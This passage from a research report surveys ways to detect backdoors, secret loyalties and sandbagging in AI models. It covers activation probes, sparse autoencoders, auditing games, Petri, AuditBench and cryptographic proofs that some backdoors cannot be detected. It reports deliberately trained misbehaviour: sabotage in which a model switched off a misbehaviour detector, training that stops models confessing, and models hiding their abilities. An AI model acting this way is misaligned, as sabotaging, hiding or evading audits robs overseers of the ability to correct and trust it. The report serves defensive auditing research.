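Such a probe can detect when a backdoor is triggered while the model is in use. It cannot show before release that a model has no backdoor, because the activations change only when the trigger is present, and testers who don't know the trigger may never type it. The operator also has to choose the score above which the probe flags a prompt. Without triggered prompts, they can base that choice only on the scores of ordinary prompts.

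Anthropic itself warned that this signal might be an artefact. One line of later research found that a common way of making test models leaves unusually strong traces. Another found that a probe that seemed suitable could miss backdoors planted during pretraining.

### Comparing a model with an earlier version

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after fine-tuning on a narrow subject. They ran both versions on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with that subject. At each of the first five tokens, they took the average difference between the activations:

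δ = average of [h(fine-tuned) − h(reference)].

They then translated δ into words in two ways. The first finds the tokens that the model most associates with δ. The second adds an amplified copy of δ to the activations while the model writes, which pushes the text towards what the model learned in fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the tokens included "Culinary". When δ was added to a model trained on risky financial advice, it answered a request for a joke by recommending high-growth stocks.

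The researchers tried this on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They gave the results to an AI agent, which could also ask each model five questions. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent that could only question the models identified it in 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the results got most of the finer details right for only 30% of the models.

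None of the 33 models had a backdoor with a trigger. Twenty had learned false facts, six gave bad advice, six played a word-guessing game and one showed a fondness for cats. The method found these traces because the fine-tuning had shifted the models' activations on all text, including unrelated text. A backdoor that stays inactive until its trigger appears may cause no such shift. A secret loyalty might cause one if the attacker instilled it with a narrow set of examples about the principal, but the experiment did not include a model with a secret loyalty.

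Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. Every training example concerns the same subject, so the model learns to represent that subject whatever the input. When they removed δ from the activations, the models got worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three they tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

If so, more varied training data should weaken the traces. Adding one ordinary document for every ten on the narrow subject did reduce them substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models also learned the false facts less well, and one small Llama model learned them much less well. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues therefore warn that narrowly trained model organisms may be poor stand-ins for real models, since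 a detector that succeeds on them may be detecting the narrowness of the training.

### When there is no clean reference

A defender often lacks the exact model that an attacker started from, but the method that Minder and colleagues used may also work with an earlier version of it. For five of the false-fact training sets on each of two models, they compared the model trained on the false facts with the base model, which its developer had not yet trained to chat. The agent did about as well as it had with the exact starting model, even though the difference between the models now included all of the chat training.

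Weight analysis also works without a reference model, though less accurately. When Huster and colleagues left out the subtraction step, the ROC-AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on object detection and from 0.97 to 0.90 on question answering. But the detector still had its collection of labelled clean and poisoned models. If a single downloaded model has no known relatives, neither method has anything to compare it with.

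A backdoor planted during pretraining is harder to detect because every version the developer has published contains it. Subtracting an earlier version from a later one therefore removes the backdoor's trace along with everything else the two share. A defender would have to find the backdoor within a single model, and a series of studies on the Gaperon model family gives some idea of what it might look like there.

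### A backdoor that uses ordinary parts

Gaperon is a family of English and French language models with sizes of about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its makers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German.

In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model has separate components for processing these triggers. They looked at attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. To find the heads that respond to a trigger, they ran the model on texts containing fake Latin triggers and replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output after the real trigger. If this made a French continuation more likely, the head was carrying information about the trigger. They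 used a similar method, comparing French texts with English ones, to find the heads that normally represent French.

They then compared the top ten heads from each search, using the Jaccard index:

J = (heads in both lists) / (heads in either list).

Two lists of ten heads that share five contain 15 different heads, so their Jaccard index (J) is 5/15, or about 0.33. Across the model sizes and both languages, J ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Lists chosen at random would have a J below 0.01.

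So the trigger works partly through components that the model already uses to choose its language. This is a problem for detectors that look for strange activity, because much of what happens after the trigger is normal activity at the wrong time. In the tampered traffic-sign network, by contrast, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that responded only to the sticker. Lasnier and colleagues suggest watching the components that control a worrying behaviour, rather than looking for strange activity. A defender could do this without knowing the trigger, but would need to know which behaviour to worry about.

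The overlap is only partial. Disabling the shared heads made the models considerably worse at predicting German text, with or without the trigger, but had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. The researchers suspect this is because Gaperon was trained on so much French. They leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

### A signal that the probes missed

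In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. They used 30 pairs of sentences to train a probe at each of its 32 layers to tell French from English. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer, but after the trigger they classified the model's state as English through most of the middle and later layers, and changed to French only at the very end.

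Early layers gathered the information about the trigger at its last token, and it stayed at that position. When the researchers replaced the activations there with activations from a text that had common English words instead of the trigger, about 95% of the shift towards French disappeared. This worked at an early, a middle and the last layer. The model therefore contained a signal to switch to French in a form that a probe for French could not detect.

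A probe for the right concept can therefore still miss a backdoor. The switch is detectable in the last layer, but by then the model is about to write in French, which anyone could see in the output. The finding does not contradict the sleeper agent result, because the concept, the model and the method of planting the backdoor were all different. But it shows that a probe's success on one kind of backdoor is weak evidence that it will work on another.

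Kulumba and colleagues describe the hidden signal as perpendicular to the direction that separates French from English. The geometric evidence for this is weak because the model had no stable direction for French in the layers where the signal was best hidden. The replacement experiment does not depend on this interpretation.

### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

A more flexible tool might find what these probes missed. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once:

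x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + h_n d_n.

Here x is the set of activations, b is a constant, d_j is the direction of feature j and h_j is how active that feature is. Researchers hope that individual features will correspond to things a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic.

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) trained these autoencoders on the two smaller Gaperon models. They looked for features that were active after the trigger, but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They rated each feature by its F1 score, which combines the share of triggered prompts it catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The best features scored 1.0. One late feature caught 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its alarms were correct, so it scored 0.32.

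They then switched the features off on triggered prompts to see whether the model stopped changing language, and added them on ordinary prompts to see whether it started.

- A feature taken from the attention heads detected the French trigger perfectly. Adding it produced French on only 1% of ordinary prompts, and switching off the selected features from that autoencoder did nothing to stop the backdoor.
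- Some features of the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, did control the behaviour. Switching off one set cut the share of triggered prompts that led to French from 82% to 3%. Adding a single feature produced French on 89% of ordinary prompts.
- For German, switching off a set of residual features cut the rate from 92% to zero, but adding features one at a time almost never produced German.

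A feature that only detects the trigger is still useful as an alarm, because an operator can block the prompt without understanding the backdoor. But removing the feature would stop the alarm without repairing the model, which would still respond to the trigger as before. Someone who saw no more alarms might wrongly conclude that the backdoor was gone.

All of these features were easier to find because the researchers knew the trigger. In the strongest experiments, they had also raised the share of triggered examples in the autoencoder's training data from about 0.02% to 1%. To approximate an audit of an unknown backdoor, they trained other autoencoders on text without triggers. At one middle layer of the larger model, the best features still had F1 scores of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and some could make the model change language.

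The test was only partly blind, because the researchers used triggered prompts to select the best features. An auditor without the trigger would have had thousands of features without that ranking. The autoencoders that produced the strongest language-changing features also lost much of the backdoor. When the model ran on their reconstructed activations, the trigger produced French only 16% of the time and never produced German. Antoun and colleagues conclude that autoencoders trained without the trigger can find features for changing language, but that tracing how the trigger causes the change still requires examples containing the trigger.

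## Can auditors uncover a hidden loyalty or goal by testing?

A secret loyalty may have no trigger phrase or fixed payload for a scanner to find. Auditors can still question the model and study how it behaves in situations where the loyalty would matter. Developers already test new models this way for unintended goals, and the same methods apply to deliberately planted ones.

When an audit finds nothing, the model may be clean or the auditors may have missed something. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which a red team, playing the attacker, gives a model a hidden behaviour and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it.

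### Four teams and a hidden objective

Marks and colleagues introduced this format in March 2025, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model a secret objective, a form of reward hacking (getting high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring), and trained it to conceal this. Four teams investigated the model blind, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of auditing tools. Lamerton and Roger add that sparse autoencoders could reveal the objective, but asking the model about it never worked under realistic conditions.

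People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, researchers replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. Each agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. An agent working alone found the objective in 13% of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, and running many in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. In one example, an agent used interpretability tools to find signs that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by testing the model.

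Interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning were both key to winning, and many outside auditors would lack one or both. The agents' success rates may also be lower on unfamiliar models, because Anthropic used this same game while developing the agents.

### Petri and the overt saboteurs

Anthropic's best-known auditing tool, Petri, needs only black-box access. It works in four steps:

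1. A person writes seed instructions, which describe a situation or a kind of behaviour to explore.
2. An auditor model acts out the situation with the model under test. It can write the system prompt, send messages, invent software tools and make up their results. It can also roll back the conversation and try another approach.
3. A judge model scores each transcript for misbehaviour such as deception.
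4. People read the most worrying transcripts and adjust the instructions.

Anthropic's October 2025 announcement, *Petri*, describes a first trial that used 111 seed instructions to test 14 leading models and brought out deception and attempts to undermine oversight. By May 2026 the company had used the tool to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. That month it passed development to an independent nonprofit, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. A weakness of simulated situations is that a model may recognise them and behave well because of it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the simulations more realistic.

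Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested whether such an audit would expose a model working against its developer. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's internal work and included two benign versions. When asked to fix a crashing program that monitored AI systems for misbehaviour, one saboteur stopped the crashes by switching off the detection.

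Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who did not know which of the five models were saboteurs had two hours to study the results. He classified all five correctly. He put the probability that a model was a saboteur above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the two benign models.

Without the researcher, the automated auditor would have exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It almost always noted the sabotage when summarising individual transcripts, but it left this evidence out of its overall reports on the other two. Their average scores didn't reveal them either, because all the models, including the benign ones, misbehaved in other ways. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

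These saboteurs were not trained to avoid detection, and some stated their goal outright in their private reasoning, so the result is good evidence that an audit can catch a careless attack but weak evidence about a careful one. Treutlein and colleagues expect sabotage that looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. Auditors might have to compare a model's average performance over many tasks to find it, and the researchers had not seen their automated agents do this well.

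### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger and harder test, AuditBench, which contains 56 models with planted behaviours, all based on Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. The 14 behaviours include constant flattery, made-up citations about AI safety, scepticism about AI regulation and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, one of which worked better. The 56 models cover every combination of behaviour, planting method and confession training.

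The investigator is an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It can always chat with the model being tested and write its system prompt, and the researchers give it one extra tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must narrow its findings to ten guesses. A second model checks whether any of them describes the planted behaviour. The researchers ran this test 16 times for each tested model and tool.

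Some of the tools get the model to write outside its usual role as an assistant. In text completion, the model continues plain text with no chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message. In prefilling, the agent writes the first words of the model's answer and the model has to continue from there. The researchers offered a basic and an automated version of each tool. In the automated version, another model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results.

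| Extra tool | Runs in which the agent found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| None (plain chat) | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Basic versions of these three | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Activations altered to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

Plain chat was enough for an agent to identify flattery, which appears in almost every answer. It often failed for behaviours that depend on context, because the agent may never see them. Sheshadri and colleagues list the secret loyalty to Russia among these behaviours.

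Automated user sampling helped the agent find another of these context-dependent behaviours, in which some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everybody else normally. The agent rarely noticed this with plain chat. With user sampling, the models wrote messages from imaginary users who said they worked at Anthropic, probably because their training conversations had contained such users. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. It found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on the model trained on conversations, when these models had the weaker training against confession.

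The agent's success depended as much on how a model acquired its behaviour as on the tool. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models that learned the behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models that learned it from conversations and received the stronger training, the agent succeeded in 22.2% of runs, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

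Interpretability tools followed the same pattern. On the easiest group of models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on conversations with the weaker training against confession, and lowered success by nearly four points on models with the stronger training. Such tools were key in the reward-hacking game, but that game had a single model, and AuditBench suggests that a tool's value on one model is a poor guide to its value on another.

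The test favours the agent in some ways, because the agent is told that a planted behaviour exists and gets ten guesses. (*Distill to Detect* (2026), which uses the same agent to look for hidden preferences, also tells it to look for a bias.) All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the success rate does not measure how often the agent would report one in a clean model.

### Why evidence does not always help

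A tool can bring up the right evidence without helping the agent reach the right answer. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and found three reasons for it.

- **Agents use tools too little.** In two-thirds of the runs that offered basic text completion, the agent never tried it. With prefilling, it often supplied words that the model would probably have written anyway.
- **Noisy tools distract them.** Models altered to be more honest often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries tested the model themselves only about a third as often as agents with plain chat.
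- **They misread what they find.** One planted behaviour was to become more and more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent took it for ordinary flattery. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. An interpretability tool pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code.

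Automating the tools helped with the first problem, which is probably why the automated versions did so much better. The third problem is harder to fix, because checking a hypothesis is much easier than thinking of one. More capable agents may narrow the gap. Until they do, a tool's success on its own is weak evidence that an audit using it will work.

### Auditing a narrow secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger measured how much an auditor needs to know beforehand. Their models encouraged extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views. The researchers tried five static techniques, which use prompts written in advance: direct questions, two kinds of prefilling, text completion and letting the model write the user's side of the conversation. They used ten prompts per technique and ran each prompt three times on every model.

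They repeated the audit at five levels of knowledge. The table gives the best result any technique achieved on any of the three model sizes.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the situation that activates the loyalty | 0% |
| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal | 17% |
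| 5 | Both the principal and the situation | 33% |

At the first three levels, none of 1,350 responses revealed the loyalty. The 17% at level 4 is 5 of the 30 responses one model gave when asked directly. Across all five techniques, detection at level 4 was 3% to 6%, depending on model size. Level 5 is closer to confirming a known loyalty than to an audit.

The auditors failed at level 3 even though they knew what activated the loyalty, probably because they still had to name the right politician, and the models almost never reacted to anyone else. Petri did no better at levels 1 to 3, where its scores for the trained models were close to those for untouched ones and the loyalty never appeared in its conversations. Even at level 5, the loyalty appeared less reliably with Petri than in the researchers' own test conversations. An attacker with better training data could make the loyalty more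 reliable, but it would then also appear more often when an auditor recreated the right situation.

False alarms were also a problem. Under pressure, models often make up a secret loyalty to satisfy the questioner. An AI judge marked 106 responses to the static techniques as genuine admissions, but human reviewers confirmed only 71. At level 5, where Petri acted out extreme supporters of the politician, the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 40% of conversations, while the unmodified version of the same model did so in 70%. Without that comparison, an auditor might have taken the 40% as proof of tampering.

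Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 100 random conversations from each mixture. The model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it would be as training data. They didn't tell it about the loyalty or the politician.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
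|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

These figures are rough because they come from so few conversations. If 12.5% of the data is poisoned, a sample of 100 conversations should contain about 12 poisoned ones, so the monitor gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. That hardly matters if one top rating is enough to start an investigation. But if a pretraining set contained only a few hundred poisoned documents, a random sample this small would almost certainly miss them, so the monitor would have to read far more of the data.

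A loyalty may need more poisoned data than a fixed-trigger backdoor. The backdoor reached full strength after fewer than 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty took about 60,000. The loyalty's examples also contained visibly extreme material, and poisoned data without such material, as in Phantom Transfer, could get past the monitor. Lamerton and Roger conclude that developers will probably need data monitoring and white-box audits alongside black-box tests, though they did not try white-box methods on these models.

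### Going through the likely principals

The jump from 0% to 17% suggests that auditors could try one principal after another. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that this makes loyalties easier to search for than ordinary triggers. A trigger could be almost any string or image, but only a limited number of governments, companies, organisations and powerful people are likely to be behind such an attack. An auditor can design tests for loyalty to a particular government or to the model's own developer.

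According to the same essay, each test takes much more work than trying out a candidate trigger, because auditors have to compare how the model treats the principal with how it treats others in many situations, and separate real favouritism from chance. They also need to allow for ordinary bias. A model may treat a well-known politician differently because of what people write about them online.

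Lamerton and Roger note that an auditor has to try combinations of principals and activating situations. With 50 principals, 20 situations and 20 conversations for each combination, testing one model would take 50 × 20 × 20 = 20,000 conversations. If each of the 1,000 combinations had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a clean model would produce about ten false alarms.

A small test of this idea replaced the real principal with four other politicians. When the auditor knew both the name and the situation that activates the loyalty, the static techniques gave a positive result in 18% of attempts for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. Three of Petri's four scores also distinguished the real principal from the others. When the auditor knew only the name, Petri found no meaningful difference. A list of principals is therefore much less useful without a good idea of when the loyalty would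 appear.

A hidden loyalty is easier to find when the attacker trains it carelessly. One version of the model, trained without examples of when to hold back, also encouraged extreme acts on behalf of other politicians in 19% of test conversations. Most of these politicians were politically similar to the principal, so an auditor could have noticed the model's general leaning before identifying the principal.

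A competent attacker, however, would expect direct checks. The attacker can list the obvious suspects as easily as the defender can, and train the model to deny any loyalty to them. AuditBench shows that such training is feasible. Models that had learned their behaviours from documents confessed in about 51% of tests before being trained not to confess, and in about 2% after the stronger version of that training. The behaviours remained, so the training made questions about the loyalty ineffective without hiding what the model did.

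Hiding the conduct too would make the model less useful to the attacker. If the model treats everyone fairly in any situation that resembles an audit, it also does nothing for its principal in real situations of that kind. The attacker avoids this trade-off only if the model can tell a test from real use, so the value of a list depends heavily on how realistic auditors can make their tests.

Listing principals also doesn't help detect a loyalty that stays inactive until the model receives a password, because the model favours no one before then. For loyalties without a password, *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* suggests two other approaches. White-box methods might detect signs that the model considered acting, which it must have done even if it decided not to. Auditors could also give the model access to a simulated training system and see whether it interferes,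 because a loyalty that is meant to last has to spread to later models. Both proposals still need testing.

### When a model underperforms on purpose

An attacker may instead want a model to look weak. Developers and governments test whether models have dangerous abilities, and a model that hides them could reach the public with too few safeguards. Researchers call hiding abilities in this way sandbagging. It is difficult to audit because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model lacks an ability or is hiding it.

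*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, gave auditors five models and the results of several ability tests. Two of the models performed below their ability unless the input contained a password, which let the red team prove that the ability was there. The other three were honest, but the red team had designed them to look suspicious. The reward-hacking game had no such decoys.

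The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use activation probes. They then had another 80 person-hours, in which they could also train the models. The percentages are their confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it really was | Before training was allowed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
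| Oak | Sandbagging only on computer-security challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest small model, padded to look like a large one | 95% | 95% |

The auditors got only one model right in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would average two and a half. After the first phase, they named Cedar the only model fit for release, but Cedar had learned to imitate the answers of a real, weaker model. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it answered 8, with muddled reasoning like a weak model might give. With the password, it correctly answered 11.

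The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* reports very little success with any black-box method against models the red team built to defeat the auditors. In an easier practice round, reading transcripts and trying prompts had mostly worked, though the auditors missed one sandbagging model. The difference shows how much the red team's effort mattered. Deception probes correctly flagged one sandbagging model, but Baobab's double negatives also triggered them, and the auditors did not trust the probes enough to rely on them.

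Training was the most useful method. After the auditors trained Cedar on one correct answer from a test, its score on that test rose sharply. In later analysis, a single example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The auditors ran out of time before they could try this on Oak's security challenges or on Yew. Taylor and colleagues think the auditors would probably have judged both correctly if they had tried it. Training on examples from a different test did not work reliably, because a model can sandbag on one subject and do its best on another.

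The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score did not prove that a model had been holding back. A developer who only wants to know what a model can do may not need that proof, because training brings out the ability either way. Training is less practical for open-ended work, because perfect examples are hard to write. Outside testers are also often not allowed to train the model. The AI Security Institute still considers it important to detect sandbagging, since a model that sandbags may also be deceptive in other ways.

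## Can a backdoor be undetectable in principle?

Cryptographers have proved that there are backdoors no practical test can detect, though better tools or more time might help an audit find others it missed. Their proofs hold only for particular kinds of model and attacker. Other researchers have proved that a defender can sometimes recognise a trigger in use, or make a backdoor harmless without finding it.

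### What "undetectable" means

Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights, so the same code and data can produce many different models. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, compare the models that an honest training procedure produces with those from a procedure that plants a backdoor. A test T that flags some models has the advantage

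|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags an honest model)|.

The backdoor is undetectable if this advantage is practically zero for every efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. An efficient test that flags 30% of the backdoored models would then also flag about 30% of the models without a backdoor.

A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests with black-box access cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if tests with white-box access cannot detect it either, which is much harder for an attacker to achieve.

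Both forms are usually computational, so a test with unlimited computing time might still succeed. Statistical undetectability rules out reliable detection even then, because the two procedures produce almost the same distribution of models. The total variation distance between them is the largest advantage any test could have. If it is 0.01, an inspector choosing between two equally likely possibilities will be right at most 50.5% of the time.

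### Which models and attackers the proofs cover

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants advice on which digits of their application to change to get approved. The researchers proved that, if secure digital signatures exist, whoever trains a classifier of any design can give it a black-box undetectable backdoor. This means that even someone who could run both the original and the backdoored version on any inputs they choose would have no feasible way to find an input on which the two differ.

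Their white-box proofs are much narrower. They cover two simple kinds of network, each with one layer of random features. The attacker in these proofs uses the agreed data and training method but rigs the random numbers. The proofs also assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extended white-box undetectability to deep networks that their developer obfuscates before release, rewriting them so that nobody can understand how they work. The proof requires a very strong form of obfuscation that is still far too slow for practical use, and honest developers would have to obfuscate their models in the same way. The paper also extended the result to language models, assuming a method for hiding messages in ordinary text.

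*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) gave the first statistical result for deep networks. It proved that a trainer can plant a white-box backdoor if the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, the first layer is random and stays fixed, and the later layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences. If the first layer compresses n numbers into m, the total variation distance is roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing a million numbers into 100 would give a distance of about 0.01.

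This backdoor lets its owner take any input and find a different one that the model maps to almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. That could help someone fool an image-matching system, but it gives an attacker much less control than a payload of their choice would. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that one of the white-box backdoors from 2022, though undetectable, gives its owner no real advantage, because an outsider can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples without it.

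None of these proofs covers the large language models that companies train today. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the white-box proofs from 2022 compare a model with a known distribution of random weights, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights in a pretrained model. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for modern image classifiers that defeated weight-based defences in experiments. The lack of such a formula also prevented a proof of full white-box undetectability for this backdoor.

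Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can beat guessing against every possible attack if the range of possible training examples is unlimited, even with access to the training data and the exact distribution of clean data. If the range is finite, universal detection is possible only with a very large training set. For example, for black-and-white pictures of 8 by 8 pixels, where clean and poisoned data may overlap by up to half, their formula gives a minimum of about 4 billion training pictures for an error rate of 10%.

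Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can still work in specific situations. The theorem means every detector depends on some assumption about the attack. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* made the same argument about searches of training data.

### Recognising a trigger in use

The white-box proofs concern a defender who examines a model without knowing which input matters. The task is easier if the defender only has to decide whether a particular input is a trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this as a game:

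1. The attacker chooses what kind of inputs the model will receive and a clean model f, which answers yes or no.
2. Chance selects one of those inputs as the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored model f* that gives a different answer on x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input, or f* with x*, and must say which. The defender can read the model's full description.

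Defence is possible because the trigger is random. Suppose that every model in the game outputs yes for exactly one input. If the attacker knew the trigger in advance, they could choose a clean model that outputs yes for the trigger and a backdoored one that outputs yes for some other input. In both cases, the defender would almost always see a model that outputs no for the input in question and yes for an unrelated one, and so could not tell the two cases apart.

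With a random trigger and unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε)).

Θ means "up to a constant factor", and d is the VC dimension of the models in the game, which is the largest number of inputs on which those models can produce every possible combination of answers. It measures how flexible the models are and largely determines how many examples are needed to learn one. The defender wins reliably if ε is far below 1/d.

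In the winning method, the defender runs the suspect model on random inputs, learns a new rule from its answers, and uses that rule to predict the answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the model's answer.

For example, suppose d is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million. The defender can use samples of about 200,000 inputs, since only about 18% of such samples will contain an altered answer. With enough repetitions, the proof limits the defender's error to about 3 × 1,000/200,000, or 1.5%. A rare trigger is hard to find by ordinary testing, but its rarity helps the defender here because most samples contain no altered answers.

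In general, this method takes far too long to run. Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the kind of model in question. Some kinds of model can be defended efficiently even though they can't be learned efficiently. They also proved that no efficient defence works for models that can be any reasonably sized logic circuit, assuming that strong obfuscation and some basic cryptography are possible.

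Decision trees show how a defender can do better by looking inside the model. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and gives its answer at a leaf. If the inputs are random strings of bits, a leaf reached after k questions receives one input in 2ᵏ. Suppose the backdoored tree differs from the clean one on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. The trigger must then reach a leaf at least 20 questions deep in one of the two trees, since otherwise the trees would disagree on more inputs. In a clean tree with 1,000 leaves, at most about 0.1% of random inputs reach a leaf that deep. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches such a leaf, without learning anything or testing other inputs.

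Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it uses how the model arrives at its answer. They have few other examples of such defences. For a large language model, the learning method would require training many new models on its output, which is hardly practical. A real attacker can also choose the trigger, so the guarantee does not directly apply to real attacks.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

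*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that makes any backdoor harmless, even an undetectable one. The paper compares this to washing your hands without first checking them for germs. The defence builds on program self-correction, an idea from the 1980s, in which a program that is right on most inputs helps to correct its own errors.

Suppose a model f should compute h(x) = 7x, in arithmetic that starts again from 0 at 101. The attacker has changed only the answer for input 12, from 84 to 0. Instead of asking for f(12), the defender picks a random number u and calculates

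f(12 + u) − f(u).

Because h is linear, h(12 + u) − h(u) always equals h(12). If u is 30, the model gives f(42) = 92 and f(30) = 8, and the difference is 84, the correct answer. Each input, taken alone, is equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, so the attacker can't steer the defender towards the altered one. The calculation goes wrong only if u is 0 or 12. If the defender does it five times, choosing u at random each time, and takes the majority answer, the chance of a wrong result is less than 1 in 10,000.

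With ordinary real numbers, x + u might fall outside the range in which the model is accurate. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead pick two random points that lie on a straight line with the input, use the model's outputs there to estimate the correct output at the input, and take the median of many estimates. This needs no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't grow with n, the number of values in each input. Learning a linear function from scratch would take at least on the order of n labelled examples.

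The correction guarantees a final error of at most δ only if the model's error on most inputs is at most δ/(20n), where n is the number of values in each input. With 100 values, the model's error on most inputs could be at most 1/2,000 of the error allowed in the corrected answer.

The guarantee has two conditions:

- **The model is accurate on average.** The defender can check this cheaply with a random sample of correctly labelled examples.
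- **The task has a suitable structure.** The proofs cover tasks where the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees. They also assume that inputs are spread evenly over their range. In general, the defender has to take this structure on trust.

The attacker may know the method and choose which input to target, but must not control the task. If the conditions hold, the corrected answers are essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplies, so supplying a malicious one gains them almost nothing.

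Without any structure in the task, the defence takes no less work than training a new model, because the model's answers on other inputs provide no information about the input in question. Averaging the answers to slightly altered versions of that input isn't a safe substitute, since an attacker can corrupt all of those answers too. Few people would expect a language model's task to be close to a linear function or a simple polynomial. The researchers describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real systems.

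### Backdoors learned from poisoned data

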